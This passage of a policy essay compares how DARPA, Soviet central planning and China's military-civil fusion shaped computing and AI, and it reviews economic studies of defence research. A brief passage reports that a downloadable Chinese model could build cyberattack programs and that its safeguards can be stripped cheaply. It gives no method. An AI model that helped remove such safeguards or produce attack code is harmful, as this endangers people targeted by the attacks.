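If DARPA had never funded AI, the United States would have had fewer AI researchers and weaker computer science departments in the 1970s and 1980s. Speech recognition and driverless cars would probably have come a few years later. The case that language models would also have been delayed is weaker, since they depend on cheap graphics chips and on methods funded mostly by the Navy, Canada and private companies. A fair guess is that DARPA sped up deep learning by zero to five years, mostly through the people it trained. Its investment in the internet may have mattered more than its AI programmes, because the photographs in ImageNet and the text that trains language models came mainly from the web.

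DARPA may also have delayed neural networks. It gave most of its early AI money to laboratories run by Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, all of whom preferred the symbolic approach. When one funder outspends the rest of the world, students and journals tend to follow its preferences. With a tenth of that money, neural network researchers might have found and used backpropagation in the 1970s.

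But an earlier start would probably not have brought the 2012 breakthrough forward by much. Researchers had backpropagation from 1986 and convolutional networks from 1989, but few worked on neural networks for the next twenty years because computers were too slow and labelled datasets too small. Japan's ministry also chose logic over learning, independently of DARPA, even though Kunihiko Fukushima had built a forerunner of the convolutional network at Japan's public broadcaster in 1980. DARPA's preference therefore most likely slowed the improvement of neural networks for a decade or so, after which the field would have had to wait for better hardware anyway.

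## Soviet computing

The Soviet Union integrated the state and the computer industry almost completely. The state owned every computer factory, employed every engineer and bought nearly every machine. Some Americans feared that this would work. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, would bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought that self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet factories by 1970 (Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*). But by 1973 the Soviet Union had less than a tenth as many computers as the United States.

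### A respectable start

In January 1950 the Soviet government assigned two secret teams to build large computers for military calculations. The Academy of Sciences worked on the BESM and a machine-building ministry on the Strela. Meanwhile, Soviet newspapers mocked American "thinking machines", and libraries withdrew the book that founded cybernetics. The military computer specialists who later defended cybernetics had read the book in the classified sections of research libraries.

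The Strela won the contest in 1954. Seven copies were used on problems such as the hydrogen bomb and missile defence. An improved BESM became the fastest computer in Europe. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on Western export controls, Cappiello (2010) judges that Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s.

The Soviet Union was weaker at manufacturing computers than at designing them. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), by the Kiev computer designer Boris Malinovsky, is part history and part memoir, and includes his colleagues' recollections. Its editor, Anne Fitzpatrick, writes in the introduction that the Soviet computer industry always lagged behind those of the United States and Europe, partly because the country had never had a large punched-card industry. IBM had been leasing punched-card machines to offices for decades, so it already knew thousands of likely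 customers for computers.

In the mid-1960s the government reorganised the industry under central ministries. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, which also made radar and missile-defence electronics, took charge of general-purpose computers, while the Ministry of the Electronics Industry made the chips. Both ministries were part of the defence industry. The radio ministry also took over Sergei Lebedev's institute from the Academy of Sciences. Lebedev had designed the BESM, and Malinovsky thinks the transfer did great harm, because scientists had some freedom at the Academy but worked under orders at a ministry.

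### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were generally incompatible with one another. Even machines of the same model often differed, so users had to write much of their own software. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that by 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing.

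Bashir Rameev, who had designed a family of compatible Soviet computers called Ural, wanted to build on domestic experience. He and his ally Mikhail Sulim, the deputy radio minister, also favoured working with the British company ICL, which offered full documentation and training and hoped to develop the next generation of computers jointly. Their opponents wanted to copy IBM's System/360 without the company's help, because the United States had banned the sale of such computers to the Soviet Union.

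The exact date when the government chose IBM is uncertain. An expert commission voted for copying in 1967, over the objection of the mathematician Viktor Glushkov. Holland (1974), in RAND's *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior official had leaked such a decision at least five years before its official date of December 1969. At a decisive meeting that month, where Rameev took notes, Sulim said that mastering IBM's operating system would take 700 people and 2,200 person-years. Supporters of copying replied that switching to ICL would waste a year or more of work and that East Germany was already making good progress with its own copy. The radio minister, Valery Kalmykov, acknowledged that ICL offered direct contact with the manufacturer, but chose IBM. Sulim resigned and Rameev asked to leave the project.

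Malinovsky blames this decision for the decline of Soviet computing, but he sides with the designers who lost. Although Lebedev argued against copying at the meeting, his institute had seen merits in the System/360 in 1966, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. In *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the CIA's Office of Economic Research called the concept sound because it saved design work and gave access to IBM's large software library.

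Production was the bigger problem. In 1967 Soviet factories were not yet making integrated circuits or multilayer circuit boards in quantity, and magnetic disks were at an early stage. A modern family of Soviet-designed computers would have needed these parts too. The copies, called Ryad, were due to go into production in 1970 but were at least three years late. The Soviet Union apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 a year by 1975, but CIA analysts expected a few hundred.

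### How far behind

The same CIA report gives the best overall comparison from the early 1970s.

| Measure | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Computers made in 1972 | about 1,300 | more than 20,000 |
| Computers in use, 1973 | about 8,500 | more than 100,000 |
| Typical running time before a failure | 20 hours (Minsk-32) | several hundred hours |
| Cost of developing the main computer family | 10 billion roubles ($13.8 billion at the official rate) | $5 billion (System/360) |
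| People employed | 300,000 (Ryad, including Eastern Europe) | 172,000 (whole computer industry, 1972) |

Copying IBM cannot explain the first three rows, because nearly all the Soviet computers in production in 1973 were still older domestic designs. The last two rows suggest that Ryad did not fail for lack of money or people, although the rouble figure is an early estimate by a Soviet official.

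Rameev later measured the gap in years by listing the 13,613 general-purpose computers in use in the Soviet Union on 1 January 1989 and matching the main models with IBM machines of similar nominal speed. The most common, the ES-1022, had entered production in 1974 and matched an IBM model from 1965. Ten models made up three-quarters of the total. Weighted by the number in use, they had entered production about five years after their IBM equivalents, which dated on average from 1971 or 1972. A typical Soviet computer in use in 1989 therefore performed like an American design that was about 17 years old. Soviet factories were never that far behind, but they made too few new machines to replace the old ones.

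### Glushkov's network

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed a national network of military computer centres that would also help manage the economy in peacetime. The armed forces did not want to mix military and civilian work, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Kitov, who had also criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, lost his job and his Party membership.

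Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 with the support of Alexei Kosygin, soon to be prime minister. His plan, later known as OGAS, would have linked about 100 large computing centres with some 20,000 smaller ones in factories and ministries. Officials anywhere could have retrieved data from the whole network. The state would still have planned the economy, but CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that computer models were supposed to speed up its decisions. Glushkov estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and return 100 billion or more. He told Kosygin that the job was harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it involved industry, trade, planning and administration all at once.

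Every agency that stood to lose control of its own data had a say in the plan. The head of the Central Statistical Department argued that Lenin had founded his department and that it was managing well. In 1964 the government nevertheless assigned him to rework the plan. Two years later it handed the plan to Gosplan, the state planning agency. By 1968 Gosplan had produced only a proposal that each ministry build its own system.

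News of the ARPANET revived the plan, and on 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He wanted a new state committee to run the system. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, replied with a story about a poultry farm where a computer played music when a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating the other poultry farms first. Two years later, Glushkov learned that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the Party would use the committee to check on Kosygin's decisions. The Politburo approved a network of computing centres but dropped the economic models and reduced the proposed committee to a department of an existing one. The ministries then built separate systems that could not exchange data.

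This account comes mostly from Glushkov, who dictated it on his deathbed in 1982 and also suspected the CIA of turning Soviet leaders against him. But historians agree with him about the infighting. A conference paper, *The Soviet Internet*, rules out technical backwardness as the cause of the failure, because Soviet military networks worked. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts the Soviet rivalries with the well-managed subsidies and collaboration behind the ARPANET. DARPA's office could also start with four computers and needed hardly anyone's permission, whereas Glushkov needed most of the government to agree.

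The Politburo may have been right to doubt the economic part. Factory managers and local officials routinely sent false figures to Moscow, and a faster network would only have delivered them sooner. The greater loss was probably a civilian network that people could have put to other uses, as Americans did with email.

### Why the factories made so few

In America, businesses bought most of the computers, and their orders funded the development of better ones. Soviet organisations had much less use for them. Time magazine reported in the late 1970s that the Soviet State Bank, the largest in the world, had no modern computerised system for accounts, and that shops did not use computers to track stock. Aeroflot, the national airline, had bought two American computers to handle international bookings but had not computerised domestic ones.

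Soviet computers did not always reach the customers who wanted them. In 1958 Nikolai Brusentsov's team at Moscow State University built the Setun, a small, reliable computer. Buyers in both Eastern and Western Europe wanted it, but the foreign trade ministry filled none of their orders. The factory in Kazan made only 50 because it earned too little on each one. Brusentsov could not leave the university and start a company, as American engineers did. The university eventually moved his laboratory to a windowless attic in a student dormitory and threw the original Setun away.

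The learning curve for semiconductors gives a rough estimate of how much low output raised the cost of Soviet computers. In 1973 the United States had about twelve times as many computers as the Soviet Union, a difference of 3.6 doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 25%, greater experience alone would have reduced American costs to about 36% of Soviet costs (0.75^3.6). This assumes that computers followed the same learning curve as chips, and it uses the number of computers in use as a stand-in for the number ever made. The estimate probably understates the Soviet disadvantage, because Soviet output was divided among many incompatible models.

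Secrecy made it harder to learn from other people's work. When Sulim was an engineering student in Kiev, his institute taught nothing about digital computers, although Lebedev had a working one in the same city. Glushkov's plan stayed secret until 1977, and officials burned the economic part of an early version without leaving his institute a copy.

A ministry's mistakes were also hard to correct. IBM declined to use integrated circuits in the System/360, but American chipmakers could sell to the Air Force and NASA instead. Soviet ministries competed constantly, but for authority and budgets rather than customers. After Kalmykov chose to copy IBM, nobody else in the Soviet Union could finance a rival family of general-purpose computers and prove him wrong.

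### Poverty and export controls

The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, but this cannot explain the whole gap in computing. Western estimates in the early 1970s put the Soviet economy at around half the size of the American one, yet the country had less than a tenth as many computers. Japan had a smaller economy than the Soviet Union but made more than twice as many computers in 1972.

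Western export controls probably did more damage. Computers were among the most tightly restricted goods, and CIA analysts thought further Western help would be critical to mass-producing Ryad. But the Soviet Union had already obtained a lot of Western chipmaking equipment despite the controls, and its ministers had turned down ICL. Cappiello argues that looser controls also did harm. Soon after the United States began allowing some sales of computer production lines to Eastern Europe in 1967, the Soviet government shifted resources from its own research to foreign technology. In her view, policies on both sides widened the gap.

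### Rockets and computers

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961, so integration did not hold back every technology. One explanation is that integration works better for single products that a government can specify, test and declare finished than for technologies that improve as many people use them.

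Soviet computing provides a partial test, because the same institutions made both one-off and mass-produced machines. They did well when a laboratory or the military needed a few powerful computers. By Malinovsky's account, Lebedev's M-20 was briefly the fastest computer in the world in the late 1950s. In the 1980s Glushkov's institute designed a supercomputer that a government commission rated at half a billion operations a second, but factories made very few. The institutions struggled when thousands of users needed cheap, reliable machines with shared software.

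Glushkov offered another explanation, which was that the leaders of the bomb and rocket programmes had a patron in the Politburo who could settle disputes at once, and he had none. That may well explain what happened to his network, but it is a weaker explanation for Ryad, which received enormous resources from the government. A single end product did not guarantee success either. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, partly because its rocket designers were feuding. The distinction between the two kinds of technology is a useful guide, but a few cases from one country cannot establish it as a rule.

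A government could train one large model, or build an AI system for one military task, as a concentrated project rather like a rocket programme. But AI companies use sales to help pay for their next models, depend on chips that are cheap because factories make so many, and learn from customers who find faults and unexpected uses. In these ways AI is much more like the computer than the bomb. This could change if AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, because a closed programme would then need customers less.

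The Soviet record is therefore a strong argument against a national project that replaces the commercial AI market, but a much weaker one against a project that leaves the market in place, as China's military-civil fusion largely does.

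## What statistical studies of defence research find

Anyone can support a thesis about defence research by choosing the right cases, so economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying many programmes at once, including failures. They measure what happened afterwards to companies' own research spending or to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

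### Why simple comparisons mislead

Simple comparisons can misjudge the effect of public research money because governments don't hand it out at random. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed Washington into spending more on space research but also proved that such research could succeed. American rocketry might have advanced quickly even on a smaller budget, but a simple comparison would credit the budget with all of the progress. Comparisons can also understate the benefit of public money. If a government supports industries whose own research is shrinking, its money will seem to reduce private research when it actually kept that research from shrinking further.

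Allocating research funding by lottery would solve the problem, but no government does this. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the research was.

One way to test whether defence funding increases private research is to use an instrument, an outside event that changes an industry's funding but does not affect its private research in any other way. Suppose aerospace firms usually get 40% of a country's defence research money and textile firms get 1%. If a distant war adds $10 billion to that research budget, aerospace can expect $4 billion of it and textiles $100 million, regardless of what engineers in either industry were about to discover. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, the public money is a likely cause.

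Another way is to study funding shocks, which are budget changes that nobody could have predicted from the state of the economy or of technology. Researchers read the records to find out why politicians made each change, discard those made in response to economic or technological conditions, and track the economy for years after the remaining changes.

### Does defence money crowd out private research?

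Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used the first method on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their data cover 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. For each industry they calculated

predicted defence money = industry's usual share × country's total defence research budget.

They had industry shares only for the United States and France, so they estimated the other countries' shares from those two. The national totals moved mainly for political reasons. American defence research fell from over 0.8% of GDP in the late 1980s to 0.45% in 2001, then rose to 0.59% by 2008 during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

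When predicted defence money rose by 10%, the public research money going to firms in that industry rose by about 1%, and the firms' own research rose by about 0.5%. This implies that a 10% rise in public research money leads to a 5% to 6% rise in private research the following year, so public money was adding to private research rather than displacing it. The three economists' article for VoxEU shows the same effect after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Private research in American aerospace, computing and communications had kept pace with other industries until then, and afterwards pulled well ahead.

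One objection is that these firms expected orders for new aircraft and would have done more research anyway. Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at military spending on wages and equipment, excluding research, which should also signal future orders. That spending did not predict private research, which makes the objection less likely but does not rule it out completely.

They also followed about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and found that a firm whose public research money rose by 10% increased its own research spending by about 1.2%. The effect on a whole industry may be larger because competitors also respond.

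These percentages are easy to misread, because their value in money depends on how much an industry already spends:

extra private research per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research).

In 2002 American aerospace firms spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and received $4.3 billion from the government, so an extra public dollar brought in about 64 cents of private research spending. The same formula gives $6 at the average spending levels in the OECD data. Since defence money goes mostly to industries like aerospace, 64 cents is the better estimate for defence contracts.

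The estimate also should not be applied to AI, because the formula assumes that the percentage effect is the same everywhere. If companies spent a hundred times as much on AI research as the government did, the formula would imply that each public dollar attracts $52, a figure that comes entirely from that assumption.

Crowding in also requires that firms can find more researchers to hire. In the OECD data, public funding was associated with a large increase in the number of research workers and a smaller increase in their pay, so firms were evidently finding extra staff. Where specialists are scarcer, more of the money would go into salaries. Not every programme crowds research in. Irwin and Klenow found that members of the chip consortium SEMATECH spent less on research overall.

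The effect on productivity was positive but small. According to Moretti and colleagues, extra defence research worth one percentage point of an industry's output raised its annual productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06%. They estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to the country's annual productivity growth. They could not confirm the productivity result in the French data because their instrument was too weak there.

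Some of the benefit also went abroad. When one country's government spent more on research in an industry, firms in the same industry in similar or nearby countries did more research too. This is good for the world economy but less welcome to a government trying to stay ahead.

### Civilian and defence programmes compared

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) studies shocks to American research funding from 1947 to 2019. It covers the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which together account for about 90% of federal research spending. Whenever an agency's research funding rose by at least 5% in a year, or fell by at least 2.5%, Fieldhouse and Mertens read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why.

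They found 257 such changes and set aside 46 that were reactions to the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package. For the remaining changes, they estimated

productivity h quarters later = γₕ × funding change + controls + error,

with a separate γ for each quarter up to 15 years ahead. The controls include past productivity and the share prices of high-technology, manufacturing and health companies, since investors may notice a promising technology before Congress funds it. This is a partial answer to the Sputnik problem.

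They measured the size of each shock by its effect on research capital, the accumulated value of past research after depreciation. When a civilian shock raised the government's total research capital by 1%, productivity hardly changed for several years, then rose to about 0.2% above its original path after 15 years. Valuable patents, new science doctorates and books on technology all increased before the full productivity gain appeared, as expected if the research caused it.

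Part of the gain came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. Without that part, 1% more research capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. Government research capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so

annual return = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8.

Each extra dollar of civilian research capital therefore adds about $1.80 a year to national output. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140% to 210% a year, depending on the method, before subtracting about 16 percentage points for depreciation. The best comparable estimate they cite for private research is 55%.

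By contrast, productivity rose between about two and eight years after a defence shock, but the gain then disappeared. By the end of the 15 years, productivity was, if anything, lower than it would otherwise have been, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The defence estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive, negative or zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens used both kinds of shock to estimate the civilian and defence effects together. They found that 1% more research capital from civilian programmes raised productivity by 0.10% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.19%). For defence programmes the estimate was −0.07% (−0.27% to 0.40%), so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a gain four times the civilian estimate. A simpler calculation puts the upper limit for defence at only 0.04%, but it doesn't separate defence research capital from civilian,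 and Fieldhouse and Mertens think its central estimate is probably biased.

They suggest several reasons why defence research might do less for the economy. Much of it is secret, while NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices that help companies use their results. Defence money is also spent more on development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Development takes up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar, whereas up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar goes to basic research, which others can build on more easily.

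Another possible explanation is that the benefits of defence research may take longer than 15 years to arrive. The ARPANET is consistent with all of these explanations. Its research was open and fairly basic by military standards, yet the general public didn't start using the internet until about 25 years later.

Most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, whose budget grew because of a contest with the Soviet Union. Excluding NASA leaves the central estimate at 0.11% but makes it less certain. The estimates also become less precise without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race was getting under way. The better results for civilian research therefore fit the view that a government can respond to a rival through a largely open agency and still benefit the wider economy. They don't show that geopolitical rivalry is bad for innovation.

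### Wars and the moon programme

*The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025), which covers the longest period, finds more benefit from defence spending than other studies do. It uses news about future American military spending from 1890 to 2015. After an unexpected military build-up, output and productivity rose for a few years, slowed down, and rose again from about the eighth year. Over 15 years, each extra dollar of government spending was associated with $1.70 to $2 of extra output.

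The paper attributes the second rise to research. Government purchases of all kinds increased at first, but only spending on public research was still clearly higher ten years later.

This evidence comes mostly from very large wars. The result holds if one leaves out any one or two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but without all three the long-run effect is small and statistically insignificant. The 125 years of data contain only eight separate 15-year periods, so a few episodes inevitably have a large influence on the result. The study also measures the effect of total military spending, and public research in a build-up includes civilian work. It supports the view that national mobilisation can have lasting economic benefits, as Gross and Sampat found for patents after the Second World War, but it is much weaker evidence about peacetime research contracts.

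Kantor and Whalley (2025) found in *Moonshot* that NASA's research spending during the race to the Moon produced lasting growth in manufacturing in the places that received it. The gains were about as large as economists usually find for other government spending, so the programme may have helped local industry no more than another programme of the same cost would have. However, local manufacturing figures would miss many of the benefits of better satellites or computers.

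### Who chooses the projects

National totals combine well-run programmes with badly run ones. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of running US Air Force research competitions for small firms. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, while in open ones it invited firms to propose anything that might be useful.

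Firms that narrowly win a competition are much like firms that narrowly lose, so comparing them is close to comparing firms picked by lottery. Winning an open competition, in which the military does not specify the product, made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win later military contracts, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on these outcomes. Defence money thus seems to do more for small firms when they have this freedom, which also helped the ARPANET.

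DARPA's programme managers have a lot of freedom to choose whom they fund. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), uses freedom-of-information requests to trace the agency's payments from 2012 to 2019. It finds that organisations got 28% more money a year when the manager funding them had previously worked or studied there. These organisations also applied for more patents in the project's field, even after allowing for their earlier patents and any earlier DARPA funding.

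Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this reflected managers' inside knowledge of who could do the work, rather than favouritism. Recipients showed no such advantage in projects that began before the connection arose. The pattern was strongest among private companies, which publish little about themselves.

A simpler explanation is that connected recipients produced more patents because they had more money. The comparisons do not adjust for the size of the current grant. The study also does not compare recipients with unfunded applicants, so it provides evidence about how DARPA picks recipients, but not about whether DARPA's money speeds up their work.

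### Putting the results together

| Study | Design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Predicted defence money as an instrument; OECD industries and French firms | Private research; productivity | 10% more public money brings 5–6% more private research in an industry; small productivity gain |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US funding shocks since 1947 | Productivity over 15 years | Up about 0.2% for 1% more research capital through civilian programmes; no reliable lasting gain from defence |
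| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | News of US military spending, 1890–2015 | Output and productivity over 15 years | Lasting gains, but only if the data include at least one of three major wars |
| Kantor and Whalley | Local NASA spending in the space race | Manufacturing | Lasting growth, similar to that from other government spending |
| Howell and colleagues | Narrow winners and losers of Air Force competitions | Venture capital, patents, military contracts | Gains from open competitions; none measurable from conventional ones |
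| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Connected and other DARPA recipients | Patents, citations, military contracts | Connected recipients do better; no unfunded comparison |

The OECD and American results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. Moretti and colleagues measured private research one year after a change in public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found crowding in at first, with private research capital up by as much as 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital five years after a defence shock. It eventually fell to as much as 88 cents per dollar below where it would have been without the shock. Firms may have expanded their research during a military build-up and cut it back when the contracts ended. Both studies also found some productivity gain in the early years.

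Clancy suggests the difference may also arise because the OECD estimates partly reflect civilian research that grew at the same time as defence research. This is plausible because, in the American data, civilian research capital rose by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital. However, the OECD result hardly changed when Moretti and colleagues controlled for public research at universities and government laboratories.

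On this evidence, defence research probably increases private research for several years. In the industries studied, it did not mostly displace private work, contrary to what some critics expect. Outside major wars, the evidence that it permanently raises national productivity is much weaker. If a government mainly wants economic growth, there is better evidence for spending the money on civilian research.

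### Productivity and arrival dates

None of these studies estimates when a transformative technology would have arrived without defence money. Their productivity gains can be converted into time only for the economy as a whole. American productivity has grown by about 1% a year since 1970, so the 0.2% gain from civilian research equals roughly ten weeks of ordinary growth. That average does not show whether any one technology came ten years early or would have come anyway.

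National budget totals also hide small programmes such as the ARPANET, which cost far too little to stand out among the Pentagon's research projects. A defence research system could produce a technology as important as the internet, along with hundreds of disappointing weapons, and still show no reliable effect on productivity. The atomic bomb is an even clearer example. These productivity figures measure the output of private business, and a bomb adds nothing to that, however many years the Manhattan Project saved.

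## China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's national policy of joining its military and civilian research, industry and talent. Americans who want a closer union of state and industry often cite it to argue that the United States must do the same or lose its lead in AI. China's example supports their argument better than Soviet computing does, because China's AI companies compete for customers and investors instead of taking orders from a ministry.

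### The plan

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned weapons makers to produce civilian goods as well, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Politburo set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it. Xi wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on the technology of the whole civilian economy. He also wants outside firms to compete with the state-owned companies that have long dominated China's defence industry, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

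Officials pursue these aims partly through guidance funds, which put public money into chosen companies and try to attract private investors alongside it. The PLA advertises contracts on public websites so that firms without military connections can bid. Universities run joint laboratories and research projects with defence companies. Tsinghua University, a leading centre of AI research, has cooperation agreements with two state-owned aerospace groups. The government also offers subsidies and tax breaks to civilian firms that adapt their products for military use, as The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* explains.

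The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is close to what Xi wants. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested. The PLA's Rocket Force has since flown Tengden's TB-001 combat drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. But McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system, so the plan had produced few such successes in its first decade or more.

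### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The purchases ranged from language models to drones and logistics systems. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, they looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value ($ million) | Share of value | Average contract |
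|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 242.9 | 63% | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 43.4 | 11% | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 100.8 | 26% | $170,000 |

The 410 is an estimate based on the average contract value and the share of notices that gave no price. Among these 338 suppliers, private firms won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Their bids succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. The true success rates are lower for everyone because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

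The study may overstate the private share, since it counts a company as private if the company doesn't report state ownership on its website. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build the government's surveillance systems, and iFlytek executives still benefit from it. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the private firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

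State-owned companies also keep most of the large weapons contracts and face little competition for them. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radar and command systems, won 90 of the AI contracts, more than any other state-owned company. A newcomer that wants classified work first needs a secrecy clearance, and a small firm may not have the time or money to get one. Even the public notices can be vague, such as one for a control simulator for "a certain type of UAV" (drone).

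Private firms are nevertheless selling the PLA a good deal of AI, and the market is growing. There were a fifth more notices from May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. It is less clear whether fusion caused this. Of the private suppliers, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy, but Chinese technology companies were booming then anyway. McFaul and colleagues don't claim to know whether the policy or the boom mattered more.

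The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices with a listed price totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. This total excludes classified contracts, which could be worth much more. But the published contracts could not have paid for China's leading AI models, and the most successful private bidders specialised in speech recognition, satellite data and drones.

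### Who paid for China's best models

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Claims Journal (2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it alongside the fund. Its R1 model caused a sensation in January 2025, but the company did not take outside money until June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of that round himself and that the main backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

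Most of the state's investment in DeepSeek came later, in October 2026, when the company raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, state investors supplied 27% of the October money, up from 2% in June, and about 19% of the two rounds together. They included two state telephone companies and the insurer China Life. The national AI fund put in only 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) each time, but in the first round it alone received voting rights.

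Other developers depend on the state to different degrees. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models mainly from its online shopping and cloud-computing businesses, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax raised most of their early money from technology companies and venture capitalists. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is closer to the government. It grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and investment funds owned by several Chinese cities have bought stakes in it.

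The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China see a larger role for the state. They write in a joint report that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing are keeping the leading developers going through heavy losses. Subsidised computing would not appear in a list of investors, so the funding rounds may understate the government's contribution. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have reason to stress its links with Beijing. Even so, most of the support they describe is ordinary industrial policy, and little of it is defence funding.

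So the state probably did little to bring forward DeepSeek's breakthrough. The state may matter much more for the next generation of models, now that computing has become so expensive.

### What the PLA does with them

The PLA began as a user of these models rather than a sponsor. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records in the House report. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek, and in May it asked for four families of models that would work without internet access. A notice in July specified DeepSeek for a training range where personnel practise cyberattacks. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

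All four families are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines. The PLA can therefore use them without a special relationship with the developers, much as Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support. There is some evidence of closer contact with Zhipu. The committees have "moderate confidence" that several visits to its headquarters by people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit point to a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

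### How far behind are the models?

In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers thought the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap could grow to nine months, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarising reporting by The Information. The researchers know the technology well, but their estimate came from an internal discussion rather than a systematic test.

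The House Homeland Security Committee argues that nobody should still assume a six-month gap in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites a Zhipu model that in September 2026 could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which an American company had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is hardly different from six. The example is alarming because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

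Chinese developers stayed this close partly by using American technology. They trained on Nvidia chips, which they smuggled in or rented in data centres abroad. According to Parekh, rented foreign chips were vital to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some developers also used distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers.

American companies and the US government are now trying to stop this. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more strictly in September 2026. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that host advanced chips for Chinese users. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign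 computing. If the gap widens, that will be good evidence that American inputs mattered more than fusion.

### How far behind is the computing?

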